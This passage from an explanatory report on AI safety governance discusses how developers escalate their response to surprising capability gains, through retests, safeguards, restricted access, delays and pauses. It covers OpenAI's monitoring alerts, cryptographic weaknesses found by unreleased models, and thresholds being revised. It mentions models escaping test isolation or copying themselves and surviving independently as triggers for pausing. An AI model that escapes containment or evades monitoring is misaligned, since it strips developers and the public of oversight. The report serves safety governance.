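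The release came 27 days after the first announcement and two days after OpenAI confirmed the danger level. That speed is less alarming because work on safeguards had begun before the confirmation. How a developer responds to a danger depends heavily on whether its framework already covers it. OpenAI's framework already included hacking, so a worrying result led to set steps, whereas Anthropic had to decide for itself what to do about Mythos Preview.

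OpenAI has since extended this approach. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. The company trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and it has held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

### The cryptographic weaknesses, December 2026

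*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, dated 5 December 2026, announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government before the public, named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. According to the statement, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies will move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, sooner than planned.

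Controlling the model is only part of the response in this case, because the weaknesses will remain in the affected algorithms whatever happens to the models that found them. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so others may too. Warning the government first gives defenders time to replace vulnerable systems. Withholding the methods gives them more time, but also prevents most outside researchers from checking how serious the findings are. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US briefed, has confirmed that the discovery is new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

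Public information does not establish whether the companies targeted this skill in training. Both train their models heavily on mathematics and code, which are closely related to codebreaking, and either could also have trained on codebreaking directly. A reviewer should therefore record the origin of the skill as unknown. This uncertainty need not have delayed the response, because a weakness in widely used cryptography is dangerous regardless of how the model learned to find it.

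### Matching the response to the evidence

These cases suggest a series of responses, each of which costs more than the previous one and needs stronger evidence.

| Response | Evidence that would justify it | When to end it |
|---|---|---|
| **Retest** | A score outside the usual range of forecasting error | The gain disappears, or survives, under the same conditions as for earlier models |
| **Test related skills and bring in outside reviewers** | A gain that survives the retest, especially if the developer cannot explain it | Reviewers have checked the related skills that could do most harm |
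| **Strengthen safeguards and monitoring** | A skill that could remove a real obstacle to severe harm, even if this is not yet certain | Better evidence shows that the risk is low without them |
| **Restrict access** | A demonstrated dangerous skill that the safeguards cannot yet contain, but that trusted users need for defence | The safeguards withstand determined attempts to get around them |
| **Delay release or the next large training run** | A credible path to severe harm that restricted access would not block | The developer meets safety requirements that it wrote down when the delay began |
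| **Pause development** | Signs that the model is dangerous even inside the company, such as an escape from isolation | The developer has fixed the causes, and the behaviour does not return in small, isolated runs |

An unexpected skill with no clear path to harm, such as GPT-6's protein design, would justify the first two responses. An untargeted gain deserves a wider search for related skills than a targeted one. For the later responses, what someone could do with the skill matters much more than how the model acquired it.

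Escalation need not follow this order. If a model escapes from its test environment, the developer should stop the run before investigating. When OpenAI's new monitoring system raises one of its most serious alerts, the company's safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A developer could apply the same principle to capabilities, over days instead of minutes, by delaying a release unless testers can rule out a listed danger by a set date.

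A pause also needs a condition for ending it, or commercial pressure may end it instead. Before OpenAI restarted its largest training run, it did smaller ones to see how the models behaved and whether the new safeguards worked, which produced evidence that waiting alone would not have.

### A worked example

Whether to respond depends on the costs as well as the probability of danger. In an invented example, a missed danger costs 100, a retest costs 1 and a delay costs 20. A response is worth its cost if:

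Probability of danger × 100 × share of the harm it prevents > cost of the response

If a retest or a delay would each prevent all of the harm, a retest is worthwhile when the probability of danger is above 1%, and a delay when it is above 20%. In the earlier comparison of warning signals, the broad signal (any unexpected gain) raised the probability of danger to 18%, which would justify a retest but not quite a delay. The narrow signal (a large unexpected gain in a skill close to serious harm) raised it to 53%, which would justify either.

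This simple rule flatters the retest, since a test cannot prevent harm unless someone acts on the result. Suppose instead that the developer retests and then delays only if the result is positive. A good retest detects 90% of dangerous models and a weaker one detects 70%. Both wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones. The expected total costs are:

| Policy | Probability of danger 18% | Probability of danger 53% |
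|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 18.0 | 53.0 |
| Delay at once | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Good retest, then delay if positive | 7.7 | 16.8 |
| Weaker retest, then delay if positive | 10.6 | 25.3 |

For the good retest at 18%, running the test adds 1 to the total. The result is positive 24.4% of the time, which adds an average of 4.9 for delays. In 1.8% of cases the model is dangerous and the test misses it, which adds another 1.8 on average.

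If the probability of danger is 18%, even the weaker retest is much better than delaying at once. If it is 53%, the developer should delay at once unless the retest is a good one. A negative result from the weaker test would only lower the probability to 27%, which is still above the 20% that justifies a delay, so waiting for that test could not change the decision.

The conclusions are sensitive to the invented harm values. If a missed danger had a harm value of 120 instead of 100, a delay would be worthwhile when the probability of danger exceeded 16.7%, and the broad signal would justify one. If the value were 1,000, the threshold would be 2%. People may disagree about whether to delay a model because they disagree about how bad the harm would be, even if they agree on how likely the model is to be dangerous.

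The case for a delay also depends on how much of the harm it would prevent. If a competitor is about to release a similar model, a delay by one company might prevent only 30% of the harm. The delay would then be worthwhile only at a probability above 67%, so even the narrow signal would not justify it. This is essentially Anthropic's argument against promising to pause alone. The same calculation also supports agreements between companies, because a delay that everyone joins would prevent more of the harm and be justified at a lower probability.

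### How escalation fails

In the same comparison of signals, nine out of every 11 broad alarms were false. Reviewers who see that many false alarms may develop alarm fatigue and check new ones less carefully. If this turned the good retest in the example into the weaker one, the expected cost at 18% would rise by more than a third. To limit the problem in its own monitoring, OpenAI starts with automatic detectors that need little computing power and passes doubtful cases to more thorough automated investigators. Even so, it estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, and it warns users that its safeguards will sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Developers could screen surprising test results in a similar way, with automatic retests before they call in experts.

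A developer can revise a threshold after its models appear to have met it. In April 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already met its threshold of giving "significant help" to people trying to develop new biological or chemical weapons. It argued that this reading did not match the risk it had in mind, and said it would probably revise the text. The new threshold, introduced on 26 May, requires a model to be able to stand in for the rare, world-leading experts that such a project would otherwise need.

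The change is defensible, because a threshold that any useful research tool crosses cannot identify dangerous models. But Anthropic made the change after seeing the results, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is a correction or a convenient excuse. The company has also revised its threshold for automated research twice since February. In 2024, it turned a threshold for AI that can copy itself and survive independently into a checkpoint that led only to more tests and faster preparation. A developer could make such changes more credible by publishing the verdict under both the old and new wording, and by keeping the old response in place until an outside reviewer agrees to the change.

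A rule can also fail because a company updates it too late. In April 2025 OpenAI expected to revise its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It was still planning the revision in August 2026, after it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached that level. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* notes that much of the framework dates from 2023.

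A company that delays a model bears most of the commercial cost itself, while everyone benefits if a disaster is avoided. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI has said that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other companies applied comparable standards. Anthropic also delayed pretraining new models by six weeks, which it described as unrelated to any security incident.

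Both companies' policies let them take competitors into account. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another company releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, but only if relaxing them does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. These conditions limit a race to the bottom but do not prevent one, since each company could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful company.

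On 1 December 2026, InfoCom reported that OpenAI's leaders had proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each limit. OpenAI would base the limits mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also would not reveal a sudden jump in a particular skill. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

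The people who decide whether an unexpected gain is dangerous usually work for the company that wants to sell the model. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the scaling policy make the final decision. The board and a separate trust must also approve if the company's case relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models are just as risky. At OpenAI, an internal group of senior staff makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them.

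Outside review is growing but still limited. Anthropic must commission one when a risk report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Since April 2026, its trust has also been able to request a review at any time. Neither rule would automatically trigger a review after a surprising gain in hacking ability. CSIS recommends that government agencies buying advanced models require repeated evaluations, including a new one whenever a model's performance changes materially. It also recommends that Congress fund secure facilities for independent evaluators.

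Staff who notice a surprise also need a way to contest their managers' reading of it. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a formal dissent channel that must resolve each concern rather than just record it. A representative would speak for the employee, who could then stay anonymous. A separate team would estimate the risk at every checkpoint, so that the people managing the risk would not also decide how large it was.
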